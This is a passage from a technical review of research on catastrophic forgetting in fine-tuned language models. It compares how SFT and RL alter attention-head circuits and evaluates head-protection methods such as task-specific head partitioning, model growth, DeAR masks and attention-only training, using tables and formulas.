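| Causal influence | 10.4 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |

They suggest that RL may restore parts of the circuit as training continues. But the rise from 69.8 to 72.5 percent is only eight heads, and the causal influence of the RL circuit fell by a third over the same period. The final figures also don't match the 52 and 68 percent above, although the paper describes these runs as the ones that produced its high-scoring models. For SFT, the unexplained difference is about 21 heads.

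### What the comparison can't separate

Because the RL model started as an SFT model, the experiment doesn't compare two separate ways of training the original model. The chart by epoch starts both methods at 100 percent of the original circuit, but RL should start from the share that SFT had left. If SFT had already cut that share to 52 percent, RL would have restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, rather than protected them from damage. That would be interesting, since developers often use RL after SFT, but it would need a different explanation.

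The starting point also affects what the output-divergence theory predicts. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL model's answers diverged further from the original model's than the SFT model's did, even though they report that the RL model forgot less. They take this as a sign that output divergence can be a poor guide to forgetting. But the theory predicts that RL will stay close to the model it starts from, which here was the SFT model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' finding concerns the new one. Luo and colleagues focus on old tasks, but their upper limit allows a model to diverge more and forget less.

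A more basic problem is that all the triplets came from chemistry questions. The masks therefore show which heads the original model used for material like the new task, while the forgetting benchmarks covered common sense, factual accuracy, following instructions and writing code. Some of the same heads may support those skills, but the experiment didn't test whether they do. A model that learns chemistry well might start using different heads for it without losing other skills. Learning separate masks for the forgetting benchmarks would test the claim much more directly. The paper also gives no table of scores on those benchmarks, so readers can't compare the number of heads lost with the amount of forgetting.

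Fine-tuning did not seem to change the most important heads more than others. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured a head's importance by how much disrupting it lowered the probability of the right answer. The correlation between importance and the change in the head's mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL. The p-value for SFT was 0.12, which implies that the calculation included only about 155 heads. The original and SFT circuits share about 154 heads. If the calculation used only those, it excluded every head that SFT removed from the circuit, so it can't show whether important heads were more likely to be removed.

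### Other comparisons inside the model

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) avoids the biggest problem in comparing SFT and RL by starting both separately from the same model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and traced its circuit on competition problems every 100 steps. The original circuit had 56 heads. SFT added 34 heads, while RL (using GRPO, which Dr.GRPO builds on) added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. Most of the heads added during SFT stayed in the circuit until the end of training, but during RL, heads joined and left it as the reward rose and fell.

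New heads aren't necessarily a sign of damage, though. SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of one RL run and 8 times that of the other, which could explain much of the difference, since gentler SFT forgets less. The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because RL also added many heads to a small Llama model at a far lower rate than SFT used. Another problem is that Park and colleagues traced each model's circuit using answers in that model's own style, so some heads may be new only because the text was different.

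Their ablations don't settle which heads matter. Zeroing about ten of the SFT heads reduced scores almost to zero, but zeroing is a harsh test. In a pilot with a related model, they instead replaced heads' outputs with averages. The score on one competition fell from roughly 60 to 50 whether they did this to five new reasoning heads or to five heads from the original circuit.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the connections between a model's components contributed to its answers to mathematics problems. In three pairs of models, RL generally strengthened the average connection and spread the activity more evenly. For Mistral on a set of competition problems, average connection strength rose 13 percent in the longest text samples. A fourth pair used DPO, which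 learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, and showed no consistent increase in strength.

More widespread activity would fit Rojas Nunez and colleagues' finding that the RL circuit was larger than the SFT one. But Zhang and colleagues treated each attention or feed-forward block as a single component, so we can't use their result to identify individual heads. Each RL model again started from an SFT model, and without the model from before SFT, we can't tell whether RL revived old connections or strengthened new ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure forgetting.

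The cleanest comparison is of features, recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL models separately from the same original model, on identical mathematics data. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 40 to about 70. On CommonsenseQA, its score fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after RL.

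They then trained a network to describe the original and tuned models with one shared list of features, and scored each feature by

share = strength in the tuned model / (strength in the original + strength in the tuned model)

A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, while 1 means that only the tuned model uses it. Most features scored about 0.5 with either method. SFT produced many new features, with scores above 0.8, and abandoned some old ones, which scored near 0. RL produced few at either extreme. The features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and lasted, whereas those in the RL model kept changing, much like the heads in Park and colleagues' circuits. This is good evidence that RL can disturb a model less, but features in the residual stream combine the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the scores don't isolate the effect on heads.

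### How different are two runs of the same method?

None of the head-level comparisons shows how much the results vary when researchers repeat the training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this for a network of features in Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the 10,000 strongest connections between features in different models, using one minus the Jaccard overlap as the distance:

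| | Distance from the original model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| RL | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT changed the model detectably, by more than repeated runs differed from each other. RL did not, although the model had learned its task. RL could still have changed the network slightly, in the same way in every run. The RL training was also light, and the two methods differed in more than their learning signal, because SFT used LoRA and RL updated all the weights.

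The first step in checking Rojas Nunez and colleagues' result would be to repeat the mask search on the original model. If a second search found only 68 percent of the heads from the first, the RL circuit would differ from the original circuit no more than two searches of the original model differ from each other. The Jaccard overlap of 0.52 is close to the average of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found between repeated searches of unchanged models, though they compared connections rather than heads and used a different search method.

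The next step would be to train several SFT and RL models separately from the original one. A formula in Chen and colleagues' paper shows how many would be enough. If the method made no difference, the probability that n₁ SFT runs and n₂ RL runs would fall into two completely separate ranges is at most

2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

With one run of each method, this limit is 1, because two different numbers never overlap. With four runs of each, it is 2/70, or about 3 percent.

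## Can forgetting be reduced by protecting particular heads?

If changes to certain attention heads cause forgetting, then freezing those heads during fine-tuning should prevent more forgetting than freezing the same number of random heads. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. Researchers have reduced forgetting by choosing which weights to train, but there is better evidence for choosing between types of component than for choosing between heads. In the one study that assigned different heads to different tasks, gentler training of the whole model worked about as well.

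### Separate heads for separate tasks

In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with RL on one task after another, and gave each task its own heads. (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues in the previous section.) Before training, they calculated the gradient of each task's loss with respect to each head's weights and ranked the heads by the norm of that gradient. During training, they updated only the chosen heads.

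The reasoning extends the gradient interference account. For a set of heads S, let G(S) be the norm of the gradient over all their weights. If training changes only S, in very small steps, the loss falls at a rate of G(S)², so the heads with the largest norms learn fastest at first. Now suppose the model has learned task A and trains the set S on task B. The loss on A changes at a rate given by the dot product of the two gradients, which can't exceed the product of their lengths:

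|rate of change of loss A| ≤ G_A(S) × G_B(S)

The harm to A per unit of progress on B is therefore at most G_A / G_B. This ratio is 1/3 for a head with norms of 1 for A and 3 for B, and 1 for a head with a norm of 3 for both. The best heads for a new task are those that matter a lot to it and little to the old one.

Such heads were scarce. Rank correlations between the rankings for mathematics, coding and following instructions were 0.88 to 0.96, almost as high as between different samples of the same task. The method therefore seems to find heads that are generally easy to train, not a functional group for each task. Kim's rescaling experiments showed that gradient norms also depend on how a head's weights are scaled.

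The theory also assumes that gradients change slowly enough for the first ranking to stay useful. Over a training run of length T (the number of steps times the learning rate), the average norm can exceed the initial norm by a factor of at most

√((e^(2βT) − 1) / (2βT))

where β limits how fast the gradient changes. Shi and colleagues put this factor at 3 or less in most cases. But β reached 5,450 when the larger model learned to follow instructions, and with 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, the formula gives a factor of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing. In practice the ranking held up better than that. At later checks, 72 to 95 percent of the heads in the top half had been there at the start, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

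The ranking does help a model learn a single task. Training the top-ranked half of the heads beat training the bottom half in all six combinations of model and task. It also beat training a random half in five of them, by 1.0 to 5.7 points on questions similar to the training data. In the sixth, the smaller model scored 38.6 percent on mathematics with a random half and 36.7 percent with the top half.

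For sequences of two tasks, Shi and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the heads. One gave the first task the top half and the second task the rest. The other let the tasks take turns picking their highest-ranked remaining head. In each cell of this table, the first number is the change in the old task's score while the model learned the new one, and the second is the change in the new task's score, both in points:

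| Model and tasks | Top half, then the rest | Taking turns | All heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics then coding | −1.7 / −0.5 | Not reported | −3.1 / +5.3 | −0.8 / +3.5 |
| 1.7B, instructions then mathematics | −0.3 / +5.9 | −0.3 / +6.7 | −0.1 / +11.7 | −0.2 / +10.4 |
| 4B, coding then instructions | −0.7 / +3.2 | −3.7 / +5.7 | −10.3 / +10.4 | −0.5 / +3.9 |
| 4B, mathematics then instructions | +0.7 / +4.0 | 0.0 / +6.1 | −4.1 / +9.9 | −1.0 / +9.2 |

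Dividing the heads usually reduced forgetting compared with training all of them, but it also reduced learning, and in the first row the model learned no coding. Training the whole model never lowered the old task's score by more than a point, and it improved the new task's score more than the top-half method did in every row. This is probably because Shi and colleagues used a third of the learning rate when training the whole model. On a second set of tests, with less familiar questions, neither method was consistently better. The loss of 10.3 points with all heads may also be partly due to chance, because scores after training all heads on a single task varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 10.9 points.

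Another experiment started with the model after its first task and trained either the unused half of the heads or the same half again, keeping the number of trained heads constant. When the first task had used the top half, switching to the unused half preserved the old skill better in all three sequences. For example, the smaller model's mathematics score fell by 1.7 points instead of 8.6 as it learned coding. But the unused heads were also the low-ranked ones, so training them may simply have changed the model less.

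The version in which tasks take turns is a fairer comparison because both halves contain heads of similar rank. In the two sequences that used it, switching heads gave slightly worse results on the old task than reusing them (no change against a gain of 0.8 points in one, and a loss of 3.7 points against no change in the other). On the less familiar questions, switching was better by 2.2 and 0.7 points. These results provide little evidence that keeping the heads separate matters in itself.

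Resetting the first task's heads to their original weights after training on the second task gave a more favourable result. With the top-half method, the old task's score returned to within 1.5 points of the untrained model's, as expected if those heads held everything the model had learned about that task. The new task's score rose slightly, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The changes for the two tasks therefore worked almost independently, even though the heads share a residual stream.

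Shi and colleagues also trained models on three tasks in a row, giving each task its own quarter of the heads and letting all three share the last quarter. The score on mathematics, the first task, ended 0.9 points lower in the smaller model and 1.8 points lower in the larger one. They acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks, without long chains of reasoning.

### Growing the model around its heads

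The method in *Grow, Don't Overwrite* adds capacity to the feed-forward blocks and doesn't select heads. Each feed-forward unit has input weights that determine how active it is, and output weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream. The method duplicates every unit and halves the output weights of both copies. If a unit has an activity of 3 and an output weight of 2, it contributes 6. Two copies with output weights of 1 contribute 3 + 3, so the expanded model initially behaves exactly like the original.

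Training then updates only the new copies. (In a variant for mathematics, training updates the input weights of both copies and freezes all the output weights.) Old skills may still be lost. If a copy's output weight rises from 1 to 1.5, the pair contributes 7.5 instead of 6 on old texts as well as new ones.

In tests on Gemma 3 1B, the expanded model still kept nearly all its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense used to measure forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) cut that accuracy almost to zero. The expanded model also did at least as well on the new tasks. Expanding all the layers meant training about 60 percent as many weights as the original model has. Expanding only the ten or so layers whose weights had changed most in a trial run halved that number and worked equally well, though ten random layers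 might have done so too.

The contrast with ordinary fine-tuning is probably exaggerated. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing scores about 50 percent, and a model that scores near zero must be answering in a form the test doesn't accept. The learning rate was also 0.001 for every method, 20 times the rate that *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used for a slightly larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have caused much less forgetting.

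The researchers also compared each model's ten main causal heads, and its function vector, with those of the original:

| New task | Method | Original causal heads kept | Function-vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 of 10 | 0.28 |
| Entailment | Expanded model | 5 of 10 | 0.95 |
| Translation | Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Translation | Expanded model | 5 of 10 | 0.76 |

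The expanded model kept more of its causal heads, but other heads still replaced half of them, even though no attention weight had changed. Either the altered feed-forward blocks gave those heads different inputs, or the ranking is noisy. In both cases, half of a list of causal heads can change while the model forgets almost nothing. The paper reports these figures for each new task, so they may not describe the heads the model uses for WinoGrande.

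The method is therefore weak evidence that protecting heads prevents forgetting, since the heads could just as well be stable because the model changed less. The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' function-vector penalties, even though they target chosen heads.

### Masks based on what heads respond to

*DeAR* comes closest to protecting heads by function. It adapts CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, to a new set of image categories while trying to preserve its ability to recognise others. The procedure sorts the heads in the last four layers of the image encoder as follows:

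1. Find the short phrases that best describe each head's output. For one head these include "Image with a red color", and for another "Photo taken in Tokyo, Japan".
2. Convert the phrases to vectors and cluster them with HDBSCAN. This gave 12 concepts, from which the researchers kept colour, shape, texture, object and location.
3. Assign each of a head's phrases to the nearest concept and compute the entropy of the resulting shares.

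If seven of a head's eight phrases concern colour and one concerns texture, the entropy is 0.54 bits, and the head counts as a colour head. If the phrases are spread evenly over four concepts, the entropy is 2 bits, which might make it a "generalization head". Heads in between are "mixed". The clustering algorithm groups the phrases, and entropy cut-offs then sort the heads.

CLIP's own weights stay frozen. Training adds a learnable token for each of the five concepts to the image encoder, starting at layer 9, and a mask controls which heads can use each one. A colour head lets other tokens attend to the colour token but not to the other four concept tokens. Mixed heads have no restrictions. In generalization heads, and in heads that specialise in some other concept, the original tokens and the new ones can't attend to each other.

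The researchers trained on 16 images from each of half the categories in 11 datasets, then tested the model on those categories and on the remaining ones. The last column is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only if both accuracies are:

| | Trained categories | Other categories | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| All heads shielded | 81.25 | 80.12 | 80.68 |
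| No heads shielded | 85.31 | 76.98 | 80.93 |
| Shielded by role | 85.94 | 79.73 | 82.72 |

Shielding heads by role gave almost the full benefit of both extremes. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the roles matter, because it doesn't include a mask that shields the same number of randomly chosen heads. Such a mask might also keep most of both benefits.

Two penalties in the training loss did more than the masks to preserve accuracy on the other categories. One keeps the final image and text vectors close to the original CLIP's, and the other limits how much the model relies on the new tokens. Removing the penalties but keeping the role-based masks lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points, to 74.21 percent. Removing the masks but keeping the penalties lowered it by 2.75 points.

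DeAR also provides little evidence about overwriting, because deleting the added parts would restore the original CLIP exactly. It shows that new information can interfere with old abilities as a model processes an image, and that limiting where this information flows can help.

### Training attention and nothing else

If changes to attention heads drive forgetting, a model that trains only its heads should forget a lot. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found the opposite. They taught three models that handle images and text five skills in a row: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. They measured forgetting on eight general tests. The first number in each cell is the average gain on each skill right after training, and the second is the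 final change on the general tests:

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks only | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Feed-forward blocks, output weights frozen | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

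"Attention only" means updating the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, so no head was protected. Training LLaVA-OneVision this way on clocks alone raised its accuracy at telling the time from 1 to 57 percent and lowered its average on the general tests by 0.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues think much of the forgetting is a bias in the model's output. Answers in the counting task always contain a number, so training can make numbers more likely everywhere. To check this, they had models caption ordinary pictures and recorded the highest probability of any number word at each step. Across methods and stages of training, a higher average of this probability correlated with lower scores on the general tests (rank correlation −0.84). After feed-forward training, one caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". After attention training, the captions stayed detailed and the number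 bias barely rose.

The bias could also reverse. A model's scores on general tests fell when it learned to count, then mostly recovered when it learned to answer medical questions, without any practice on the general tests. The same happened with the tasks in a different order. The skills that returned had not been erased, which agrees with the evidence on function vectors and invented people.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that changes to attention are enough to cause severe forgetting. Every head was free to change over five tasks, and two of the three models lost almost nothing. LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7 points, however, so training attention can still cause some forgetting.

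But the same table suggests that attention contributes when the rest of the model changes too. Training only the feed-forward blocks caused 33, 55 and 56 percent less forgetting in the three models than training the whole language model. That isn't far below the 64 percent that Laitinen Imanov reported for frozen attention. In all three models, training the whole language model also caused much larger losses than training attention alone and the feed-forward blocks alone did combined, perhaps because altered heads were feeding altered feed-forward blocks. If training the whole language model also updated its token embeddings and final matrix, those changes could explain some of the difference.

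Attention-only training can also protect old knowledge by learning less, as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found with facts. These are the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which trained on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
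| Feed-forward output weights only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward input weights only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward weights | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting. The models retained old facts only when training updated a single attention matrix, such as the key matrix.

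### Does it matter which weights one trains?

Training fewer weights doesn't explain Zhu and colleagues' results. In LLaVA-OneVision, the attention matrices contain about 820 million weights. The image encoder has half as many, yet training it alone lowered general scores by 10.8 points. Training the 3.8 billion input weights of the feed-forward blocks lowered those scores by only 2.1 points.

Attention makes up about a tenth of LLaVA-OneVision's weights, so attention-only training freezes about 90 percent of them. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of smaller text models, forgetting fell markedly only when more than 95 percent of the weights were frozen. With 86.5 or 93 percent frozen, the models behaved much like fully fine-tuned ones. If the same threshold applied to LLaVA-OneVision, it should have forgotten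 a lot under attention-only training.

Learning less does not fully explain the reduced forgetting either. Freezing the output weights of LLaVA-OneVision's feed-forward blocks reduced learning by 0.6 points and forgetting by 13.6. For skills like these, the type of weight one trains clearly matters.

The evidence is much weaker for individual heads. Shi and colleagues showed that choosing heads by gradient norm usually beats choosing at random for learning a task, but they didn't test whether their ranking also reduces forgetting more than a random division of heads between tasks. DeAR has no control with randomly assigned roles. Li and colleagues froze shared components but didn't compare this with freezing random ones.

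Han and colleagues ran this kind of control on the final matrix. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing its least active entries removed 42.7 percent of forgetting without reducing learning, while freezing random rows removed 12.1 percent and reduced learning by 4.5 percent. They also froze equal numbers of weights in different parts of six models. In five, freezing attention and feed-forward weights removed 0.4 to 12.3 percent of forgetting, far less than freezing the same number in the final matrix. A similar test for heads would freeze a functional group in one run and random groups of the same size from the same layers in others, then compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

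Any such method would also have to beat self-distillation, which doesn't require choosing heads. Self-distillation adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's predictions on the new data drift from those of an earlier copy. In the experiment with facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 93.4 percent of the new facts this way and still recalled 90.8 percent of the old ones.
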